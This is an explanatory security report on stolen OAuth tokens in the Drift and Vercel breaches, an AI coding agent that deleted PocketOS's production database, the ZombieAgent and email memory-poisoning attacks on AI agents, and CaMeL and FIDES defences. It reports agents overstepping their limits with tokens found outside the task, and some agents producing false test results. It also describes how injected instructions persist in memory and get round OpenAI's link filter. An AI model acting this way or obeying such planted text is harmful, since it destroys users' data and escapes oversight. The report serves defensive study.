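The application attaches the access token to each request. A Google access token usually lasts an hour. When it expires, the application uses the refresh token to get another, and it can keep doing this for months. An application that can store a secret securely must also use that secret to prove its identity when it requests a new token. A thief therefore needs both the secret and the refresh token, but an intruder on the developer's servers may find both.

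The user or an administrator can revoke the application's access, and the application then has to ask for consent again. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists six months without use among the reasons Google cancels a refresh token. Google also cancels a user's oldest token when that user has more than 100 for the same application.

Changing a password may leave a grant active, because the application presents its token instead of the password. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, lets services revoke refresh tokens after a password change but doesn't require it. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a Google password cancels both kinds of token for applications with access to the user's mail, with a few exceptions such as scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform. The rule doesn't cover an application that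 can read only calendars or stored files, so its grant may stay active after the change.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it describes OAuth tokens as surviving password changes. Someone who suspects a break-in should still revoke connected applications' access as well as change the password.

### Drift and the 700 organisations

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to their Salesforce records. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft did not explain how the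 intruder first got into the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS.

From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform that enabled the thefts. The tokens were valid, so Salesforce returned the data they gave access to.

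Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Google's figure counts organisations whose data the attackers may have reached, not confirmed thefts. Google's analysts also said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift, and that the attackers automated the theft from each one.

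The most detailed account from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), which protects and delivers websites. The attackers first entered its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next four days they listed the record types, counted customers and support cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

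### Keys in the support cases

Larsen and colleagues judged that the attackers wanted credentials more than customer records. People who ask a company for technical help sometimes paste a log or an access key into their message, and the company's support system saves it. After each export, the attackers searched the text for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

Cloudflare searched the same stolen cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers' programs use to control their Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. But it didn't begin that search until 25 August, so the tokens could have worked for at least eight days after the theft. Cloudflare could not replace credentials that other companies had issued, so on 2 September it asked its customers to replace them.

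The attackers may already have been using one victim's data against another. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried to use a Cloudflare customer's API token, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token but names other Drift customers as a possible source.

It isn't clear how far the theft spread in this way. In late August, Google's incident response firm Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations. But the last known exports were only about a week old, and a key copied from a support case works until it expires or someone revokes it.

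The attackers also had tokens for services other than Salesforce. On 9 August they used tokens from another integration, Drift Email, to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic found that the attackers had not touched its Salesforce data but had access to one of its mailboxes through Drift Email. A few messages in that mailbox contained credentials that might still have worked.

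### Revocation in stages

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google said that the attacks then stopped. The attackers had exported Cloudflare's data three days earlier. The two companies told Cloudflare on 23 August that it was among the victims.

The first revocation did not cover all the tokens the attackers had stolen. Salesloft initially said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues corrected this and reported that Google had revoked the Drift Email tokens in response to the new findings. Those tokens had probably worked for about a week longer than the Salesforce ones.

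Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys that they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel these, so each customer had to revoke the keys at the service that had issued them. A company with no list of its connections could easily miss one.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its AI Office Suite. This consumer product, released in June 2025, had agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee used a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings seem to have permitted.

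The attack probably began in February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The security firm Hudson Rock, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, found that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of this malware. The malware stole passwords and keys for several of Context.ai's systems. In its statement, Context.ai doesn't explain how the attacker got in, but it dates the intrusion into its AWS environment to March and says the attacker probably took the OAuth tokens of some AI Office Suite users at that time.

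The attacker used one of those tokens to get into Vercel. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems and its customers' data. Vercel has not described every step, but Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have found credentials in the employee's mail or files, or used the Google account to log in to other systems that accepted it.

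Trend Micro dates the initial compromise to February 2026, about two months before Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. It had first put the date at June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months, but revised it on 21 April.

Context.ai had detected the intruder in March. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, told one customer, and shut down the AWS environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens as well. Shutting down the servers did not cancel those tokens, because Google decides whether a Google token is valid. Neither company's statement gives the date the stolen token stopped working.

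### Which variables the attacker could read

Vercel's customers store settings as environment variables, which their programs read when they run. Some are harmless, such as a region name, but others are database passwords or keys to paid services. A customer can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards, although the program still receives it. The attacker listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel said it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed the marked ones, The Record reported.

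Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted in storage, but it also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypts all of them. Rauch's account fits better with Vercel's finding that the attacker decrypted them. Encryption in storage protects against someone who copies a disk, but it does little against an intruder inside a system that decrypts the values for its users.

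At the time, customers had to mark every secret as sensitive themselves, so any key they left unmarked stayed readable. The day after the disclosure, Vercel said it would make new variables sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Vercel called the affected customers a "limited subset" and later found a small number of other affected accounts, but it has not published a total. Trend Micro calculates that a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on Vercel. This counts every variable as a credential, so the real number would be lower.

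One customer said that OpenAI warned them on 10 April about a leaked key, and that the key had only ever been stored in Vercel. If so, at least one key had leaked from Vercel by then, nine days before the company disclosed the breach. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach at the time.

Customers could not solve the problem just by entering new values in Vercel. An old key works until the service that issued it cancels it, even if the customer deletes the Vercel project. Earlier deployments also keep using the old value until the customer redeploys them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

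### Measures and the steps they would have stopped

The table shows which step of each breach a measure could have stopped.

| Measure | Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Short token lifetimes | Later use of a stolen access token, but not of a refresh token | The same |
| Tokens tied to one client or network address | The attackers' use of the tokens from their own machines | Use of the employee's token from another machine |
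| Administrator approval of applications | No step, because customers had chosen Drift | The "Allow All" grant |
| Removal of unused grants | Access to companies that had stopped using Drift | The grant, if the employee had stopped using the product |
| Revoking all stored tokens after a break-in | All the exports, if Salesloft had noticed the intruder in time | Any use of the token after March |
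| Keeping secrets out of readable records | The search for further credentials | The theft of usable keys from variables |

### Shorter lifetimes and refresh token rotation

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can wait before using a stolen token. But the attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes, so even a five-minute access token would have been enough for the export. It would have been less useful for the preparation, which took more than four days. Salesloft did not say whether the stolen tokens were access tokens or refresh tokens. If the attackers had refresh tokens and whatever secret Drift used to renew them, they could have replaced each access token as it expired.

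Refresh token rotation can expose this kind of theft. The service issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the previous one, so if a thief and the real application both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The service can't determine which is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the user has to approve the application again. This works only while the real application is running. After Context.ai shut down its product, a thief could have kept renewing a stolen token without being detected this way.

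Vercel has since built a product that lets a customer's program request a short-lived token when it needs one, instead of storing a token. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026), in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, argue that keeping a token in a vault makes it harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen. With Vercel's product, the customer would have no store of tokens like the one the attackers stole from at Drift. Vercel still has to protect whatever allows it to issue the tokens, and an intruder who controls the customer's running program could request them too.

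### Tying a token to its owner

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has it, while a bound token also requires the client to prove it holds a certain cryptographic key. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recommends binding tokens with DPoP, a method in which the server rejects a stolen token if the thief doesn't have the matching key. Okta sells login software that supports DPoP.

In both breaches, the attacker had been inside the vendor's cloud environment and might have copied the key along with the tokens. Binding is much stronger if the key is stored in a security module that uses it without revealing it. An intruder could then use the tokens only while they had access to the module. If Context.ai had stored its key this way, shutting down the environment in March would have made the tokens useless, even though nobody had realised they were stolen.

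Companies can also restrict a token so that it works only from listed network addresses. Okta used Drift, and the attackers tried one of Okta's stolen tokens, but Salesforce rejected the attempt because it came from an unlisted address. This is the best evidence for any of the measures, since the restriction stopped the same attackers in the same campaign. It worked again that autumn when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a maker of customer management software, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025).

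Drift had made its address ranges available before the attack, and Salesforce could enforce them, so other customers could also have restricted access to those addresses. The list has to be precise, because the attackers connected to Cloudflare's account from an AWS address, and a rule that admitted all of AWS because Drift ran there would have let them in. Even a precise list would not have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers. Okta also complains that many services don't offer such lists.

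The restriction must also apply when an application uses its token, not only when a person signs in. Okta checks the network address at the first sign-in but not when an application later renews its tokens, so a company that relied only on that check would not stop a thief with a working refresh token.

### Approving, reviewing and revoking grants

Requiring administrator approval for applications is the clearest way Vercel could have prevented the breach. If Vercel had blocked unapproved applications from its Google Workspace, the employee could not have given Context.ai access to a work account, and the attacker would have found no Vercel token to steal. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, but Vercel's own advice that other administrators check for the application supports the point. Agents make this control more important because a vendor can easily justify requesting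 broad access for a product that acts across a person's applications.

Approval takes time, and it would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because companies had chosen Drift and wanted it connected. A reviewer could still have asked whether a chat agent needed to read every support case, since the attackers could only take data that Drift's connection allowed them to reach.

Trend Micro recommends revoking any application that has been idle for 90 days, but this would have helped only if the compromised grants were unused. Google already cancels refresh tokens after six idle months, so if the attacker stole the employee's refresh token in March 2026, Google probably issued it or the application used it after about September 2025. A 90-day rule might have removed it, but nobody has published when the employee last used the product. A review that checks only the date of last use can also miss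 an abandoned application that keeps renewing its token in the background.

Context.ai could have taken the simplest step and revoked all its tokens in March, when it found an intruder in the environment where it kept them. A vendor can do this without first proving that any were stolen. Revoking tokens normally forces every customer to reconnect, but Context.ai was shutting the product down, so its users would have lost nothing. Salesloft had less chance to revoke its tokens because it had not noticed its intruder.

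Revoking credentials late still causes breaches. In a case reported in October 2026, attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different AI models. The theft led to a malicious release on PyPI, a public directory of Python software. Nobody had revoked the key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

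### Keeping secrets out of readable records

Removing keys from the support records would have left the attackers with fewer ways into other systems, though it would not have prevented the first theft from Salesforce, and Cloudflare would still have lost its customers' contact details and messages. Cloudflare wrote software to find its own tokens in the stolen text, partly by their recognisable patterns. A support form could run a similar check before saving a message and ask the customer to remove any key it finds. The check would miss many passwords, which can look like ordinary words.

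At Vercel, this measure worked where customers had used it, since there was no evidence that the attacker read any variable marked as sensitive. The new default protects new variables even when customers never think about the setting, but it doesn't change existing ones. Vercel advised customers to review those and replace any secrets they had not marked as sensitive.

Products that connect to AI models often also store their users' keys. In October 2026, the maker of the coding agent OpenCode warned that a breach might have exposed such keys for 1.4% of its users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). Anyone who steals a key to an AI service can run up charges in its owner's name, so those users had to revoke their keys at each provider.

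## PocketOS and ChatGPT memory: one fault that reached several systems

The attackers who stole tokens from Drift and Context.ai used them to read data. If a token also permits writing, an agent that finds it can delete records by mistake, even without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle tracking software for car rental businesses. An agent can also store false information and act on it later. The security company Radware demonstrated this in 2025 by planting entries in ChatGPT's memory that changed what it did in later conversations.

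### How the agent deleted the PocketOS database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted that weekend. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage attached to a database. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the job. A single call to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's servers, then deleted the production volume in nine seconds, according to Crane.

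PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway offers, which gives access to every project in every workspace the user belongs to. He says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

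Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. If Abdelwahab's description is right, Crane's claim was wrong about environments, because a project token can be limited to one. A token limited to staging should not have worked on the production volume. But Railway's ordinary tokens seem to limit only where the holder can act, so a token for managing domains in production could probably still have deleted the production database.

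The same call seemed to delete the backups too. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Abdelwahab, however, says the call also marked the backups as deleted, so the dashboard showed them as unavailable. He says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up any backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

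### Who was responsible?

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but Crane argues that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the API and its tokens have to enforce them. Abdelwahab points to the broad token and an old API endpoint, and adds that agents often distinguish poorly between staging and production. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

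Crane also relies on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model answers such a question by writing new text, not by consulting a record of how it chose the earlier action. The answer suggests, though, that the rules were in the agent's context window and did not prevent the deletion.

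The strongest point against Railway is that its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while its API deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab says programs relied on the API carrying out authenticated requests immediately. That design was reasonable for scripts that engineers had written and tested in advance, but an agent can choose a call that nobody has reviewed.

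### Cyera's count of similar accidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a review by the data security company Cyera, opens with the example of PocketOS. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to enterprises. In 188 of these, they write, an AI system directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

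The largest group of serious cases, 65 of 137, involved deleted data or code. Most of these came from coding agents that could run destructive commands without confirmation. At Amazon Web Services, for example, an agent deleted and recreated part of a production environment while troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Another 23 cases involved hidden damage, such as invented records or false test results.

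These figures are approximate. The review's three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and its chart shows 69 deletions and 10 financial losses, while the text gives 65 and 19. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports and then reviewed them manually. Some cases involve systems that are only loosely agents, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a Sears chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database.

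Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour public and dramatic incidents, so a deleted database is much more likely to appear among their 188 cases than a wrong entry nobody noticed. They also don't know how many tasks agents completed without harm. The cases therefore show that such accidents recur, but not how often, or whether deletion is more common than hidden corruption. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to more autonomous coding tools. More users and more press interest could have produced the same rise.

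In September, after the review, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### ZombieAgent: instructions that outlast a conversation

ChatGPT can create, change and delete entries in its own memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how an outsider could use that memory to make one prompt injection last.

OpenAI had tried to keep memory apart from connected services. Once a chat had used a connector, such as the one for Gmail, it could no longer use memory, so an email could not directly add an entry to memory. ChatGPT would also refuse to open an attacker's link if the link came from memory. But a chat could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. An attacker could plant the first entry through a file that the user shared with ChatGPT, because the connector rule did not apply to shared files.

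In the demonstration, the user shared such a file once, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it to its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker in the connected mailbox whenever the user sent a message, and to carry out the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. ChatGPT then performed the attacker's task before answering, even in new chats.

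Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. This kind of harm does not require data to leave the system, so blocking outbound channels would not prevent it.

A separate version of the attack could spread to other people. An email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. Spreading this way required neither memory nor the ability to send mail from ChatGPT. A recipient was at risk only if they had also connected their mailbox to ChatGPT and asked it to do something with their email. Radware demonstrated the method but reported no real victims.

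Radware told OpenAI about the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the change stops ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the links are already publicly known. An earlier rule had prevented ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, but Radware got around it by supplying a set of complete addresses and encoding the data in the choice of address.

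This was OpenAI's second repair of a similar leak. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ZombieAgent revived ShadowLeak, a Radware attack that OpenAI had blocked. As with Copilot and Agentforce, researchers found another way to extract data after the vendor blocked the first. The new link rule makes theft harder, but it cannot correct a false medical entry that ChatGPT has already stored. Radware does not say whether OpenAI also changed how memory works.

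### Memory poisoning by email

Two papers from July 2026 tested whether an email alone could plant a false memory in other agents. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not tell the user, and acted on it in a later session. They trained a language model to write the emails by testing drafts on a simulated agent, then sent each real target only one email.

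The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. On an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 40 of 56 (71.4%). In these tests the agent checked mail on a schedule, with no user present. When a user asked for the check, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model, so a company that tested only those would have concluded that its agent was safe.

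The researchers also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The table compares this request with an ordinary request to check mail.

| Agent and model | False memory stored: ordinary request | False memory stored: report requested | Full success: ordinary request | Full success: report requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
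| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking for a report mostly revealed the false memory without preventing it. On OpenClaw, the agent still stored the memory in about two-thirds of cases, and the user would have had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Reports also don't protect scheduled work unless someone reads them afterwards.

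Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested another email attack, GhostWriter, on five agents. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% later took effect. In one example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and later sends the attacker a message the user meant for the colleague. The researchers attribute the attack's success to the lack of security checks on what agents remember, since many agents keep every interaction.

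*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that some studies measure activation only among memories that the agent has already stored, which makes rates like these easy to misread. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), for example, poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of the evaluations where the agent had stored them. The distinction hardly matters for GhostWriter, because a 60% activation rate among the 98% of memories stored is still about 59% overall.

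Zhang and colleagues started each test with the email already in the inbox, so the results don't account for spam filters. They also tested only single agents with single users, so they didn't measure how easily a false memory would pass from one agent to another.

### When restoring one system is not enough

In the PocketOS case, the damage spread through a shared token that determined which systems the agent could reach. The loss was obvious within minutes, and revoking the token would have prevented another deletion. A false memory spreads through text that the agent rereads. Each read and write can be legitimate, and there may be no stolen or misused credential to revoke.

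Suppose the online shop's agent stores a false email address for the courier firm. Over the next week it sends a delivery list there, copies the address into the customer database and adds it to a shared contact sheet. An employee finds the error and deletes the entry from the agent's memory. The database and the contact sheet still contain the address, so the agent may read it there and store it again. Restoring the database from last night's backup won't help if the backup was made after the agent added the address. The shop has to trace every copy, much as Asana's customers had to check old AI summaries for other companies' data.

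Restoring deleted data can also leave systems with conflicting records. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Customers who had signed up after the backup was made were missing from the database but still existed in Stripe, the payment service, which continued to bill them. Crane expected the differences to take weeks to resolve. That weekend he helped rental firms rebuild their bookings from payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Recovering the lost database should have filled most of the gaps, but PocketOS would then have had to merge it with any bookings made in the meantime.

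### Separate credentials for backups

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The credentials could delete the backups that PocketOS could see in its own account, but not Railway's disaster backups, which are the best evidence for restricting access this way.

A separate backup is still at risk if the same token gives access to both the backup and the original data. An account token gives access to every project in the account, so a backup in another project could have been exposed too. It is safer to keep backups in a second account and keep the credential that can delete them off any machine the agent uses. The production system can be allowed to add new copies there but not to remove old ones.

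In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread the customer sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one user reported adding another backup tool to the same project. Whether its backups would survive a similar mistake depends on where the tool stores them and which tokens can delete them.

The age of the backup also matters. PocketOS initially faced losing three months of bookings, while a separate nightly copy would have limited the loss to about a day. Keeping such copies requires extra storage and some staff time to test that they can be restored, which is little compared with losing a company's main database. Separate backups protect less well against corruption, because each copy includes any false entries already in the database.

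### Delayed deletion and staged writes

After the incident, Railway applied its existing 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. These delays would have protected PocketOS's data, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, though the service would still have stopped until someone cancelled the deletion. But if an agent deletes something less noticeable at five o'clock on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before most staff are back. A week's delay would be safer for important data, provided the agent's token cannot be used to shorten it.

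A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't cover deletions inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data this way asked Railway for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply said the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for that. An agent with an ordinary database login could cause a loss the delay doesn't cover.

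Staging a write means holding it until someone has reviewed it. Railway's dashboard can collect changes and show them together before any take effect, and Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent must submit destructive actions for this review. But staging protects data only if every route to the data requires it, and PocketOS's agent called the API directly, without staging. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools on Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because the GitHub agent in GitLost leaked a private file using only tools it had permission to use.

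Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message. This suits database deletions, which are rare enough for someone to consider each one. Agents write to memory much more often, so Zhang and colleagues recommend confirmation only for sensitive entries. A changed bank account or email address would qualify. The user should check the change through a contact method they already had, not by replying to the message that announced it.

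### Records of origin and rollback

Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording where each memory came from and logging every change. If an employee finds a malicious email, the shop can look up all the entries that came from it. Without that record, the safest option is to roll the whole memory back to an earlier date. If the false entry were 30 days old, an agent that saves 20 entries a day would lose about 600, nearly all of them correct.

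Records of origin become less useful when an agent combines several entries into a summary, unless the summary lists all its sources. They also don't show whether a message is true, since an email from a colleague's hacked account has the right sender but can contain a false address.

Filters that look for malicious text are less dependable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DataSentinel, which inspects incoming messages, missed 91.59% of the attack emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the agent's whole run, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK. Torres and colleagues had better results with AM-Sentry, which limits what an agent may save and screens memories again when the agent retrieves them. They report that it greatly reduced GhostWriter's success with little loss of usefulness. An attacker who knew the saving policy might still be able to write an email that satisfied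 it.

A recent, separate backup would have helped PocketOS more than any of these measures. For a poisoned memory, the best option is probably to record where each entry came from and roll back selectively, because this removes the false entry without discarding the rest. But rollback cannot recall a delivery list that the agent has already emailed to an attacker. The shop also needs a log of which actions used the false address, to know which customers to warn.

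## CaMeL and FIDES: checking where data came from before it is sent

A record of where each memory came from helps a company clean up after an agent has acted on a false one. Information-flow control uses the same kind of record to check an action before the agent takes it. Ordinary software outside the model keeps each piece of data labelled as the agent combines and rewrites it, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1970s, and two systems from 2025 apply it to AI agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES.

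### The rules, applied to a payroll file

In FIDES, each value has a list of people who may read it and a mark that says whether it is trusted. Data is untrusted if an outsider could have written or changed it. When the agent makes a new value from two others, the software works out the new label:

permitted readers of the result = readers of the first value ∩ readers of the second value

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists remain. The result is untrusted if either of the original values was.

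Suppose Ben, a finance director, asks an agent to compare a payroll file with an email from Dev, an outside pensions adviser. Amara, Ben and Chloe may read the payroll file, and only staff can edit it, so it is trusted. Dev sent the email to Ben and Chloe, so those three may read it, but it is untrusted because it came from outside. The label of the comparison is therefore

{Amara, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}, untrusted

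Dev is excluded because the comparison may reveal salaries, and Amara because it may reveal the email. The agent now tries to send the comparison to Ben, Chloe and Dev. The strictest rule allows this only if every recipient is a permitted reader and untrusted data did not influence the choice to send.

| Attempt | Are all recipients permitted readers? | Was the choice to send free of untrusted data? | Outcome |
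|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks the agent to send the comparison to Ben, Chloe and Dev | No, Dev is not | Yes | Blocked |
| Ben asks the agent to send it to Ben and Chloe | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| Text in Dev's email makes the agent send it to Ben and Chloe | Yes | No | Blocked |

This is the check that was missing when the shop's agent wrote to the courier.

Costa and colleagues treat the two tests as separate policies that a company can combine. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a message go out if it passes either test. Ben could then send the comparison to Dev, because the software treats a trusted request to share data as intentional. This is reasonable against outside attackers, but not against the model's own mistakes. When a user made a trusted request for Pokee to send an auditor a date and an amount, the agent added a card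 number, which only the stricter rule could have stopped.

### CaMeL: a plan written before reading the data

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text and stores its answer under a name. The planning model can use the name to pass the answer on without receiving its contents.

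Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this pattern, and Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

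CaMeL's planner therefore writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. It tags each value with capabilities, which record the value's source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents an extension of CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason. In Bob's case, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already trusted.

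In the courier example, a hostile note in the customer record could not add a tool call, because the planner would have finished the program before the database returned the record. The note might still make the quarantined model return the disputed payment instead of the address. The interpreter would block the message to the courier if the shop had labelled payment notes as internal and addresses as readable by the courier.

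The separation can also improve privacy. The company that provides the planning model never receives the records, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

CaMeL's planner writes code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. CaMeL also can't complete a task whose steps are in the data, such as "do everything on today's to-do list", because the planner can't write those steps in advance.

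### FIDES: hidden values and limited answers

FIDES works more like an ordinary agent, with a planner that chooses one action at a time and can respond to results as they arrive. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's whole context window. If a tool returns something with a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Fields that don't need hiding stay visible, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says.

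The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool by name or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also read the variable itself, but this adds the contents to the context window and makes the whole context untrusted. From then on, FIDES blocks any action that requires a trusted context.

A company can relax this rule for answers that carry very little information. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model can return yes or no, and the planner can read that answer without reading the emails. An attacker could make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it. CaMeL's program can also branch on such an answer, but only into steps that the planner wrote beforehand.

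### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. For the security tests, they paired each task with the attacks for its setting, which hide instructions in the data the agent reads. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o, and the number of attacks that succeeded in the security tests.

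| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. For FIDES with checks, AgentDojo itself had counted three successes.

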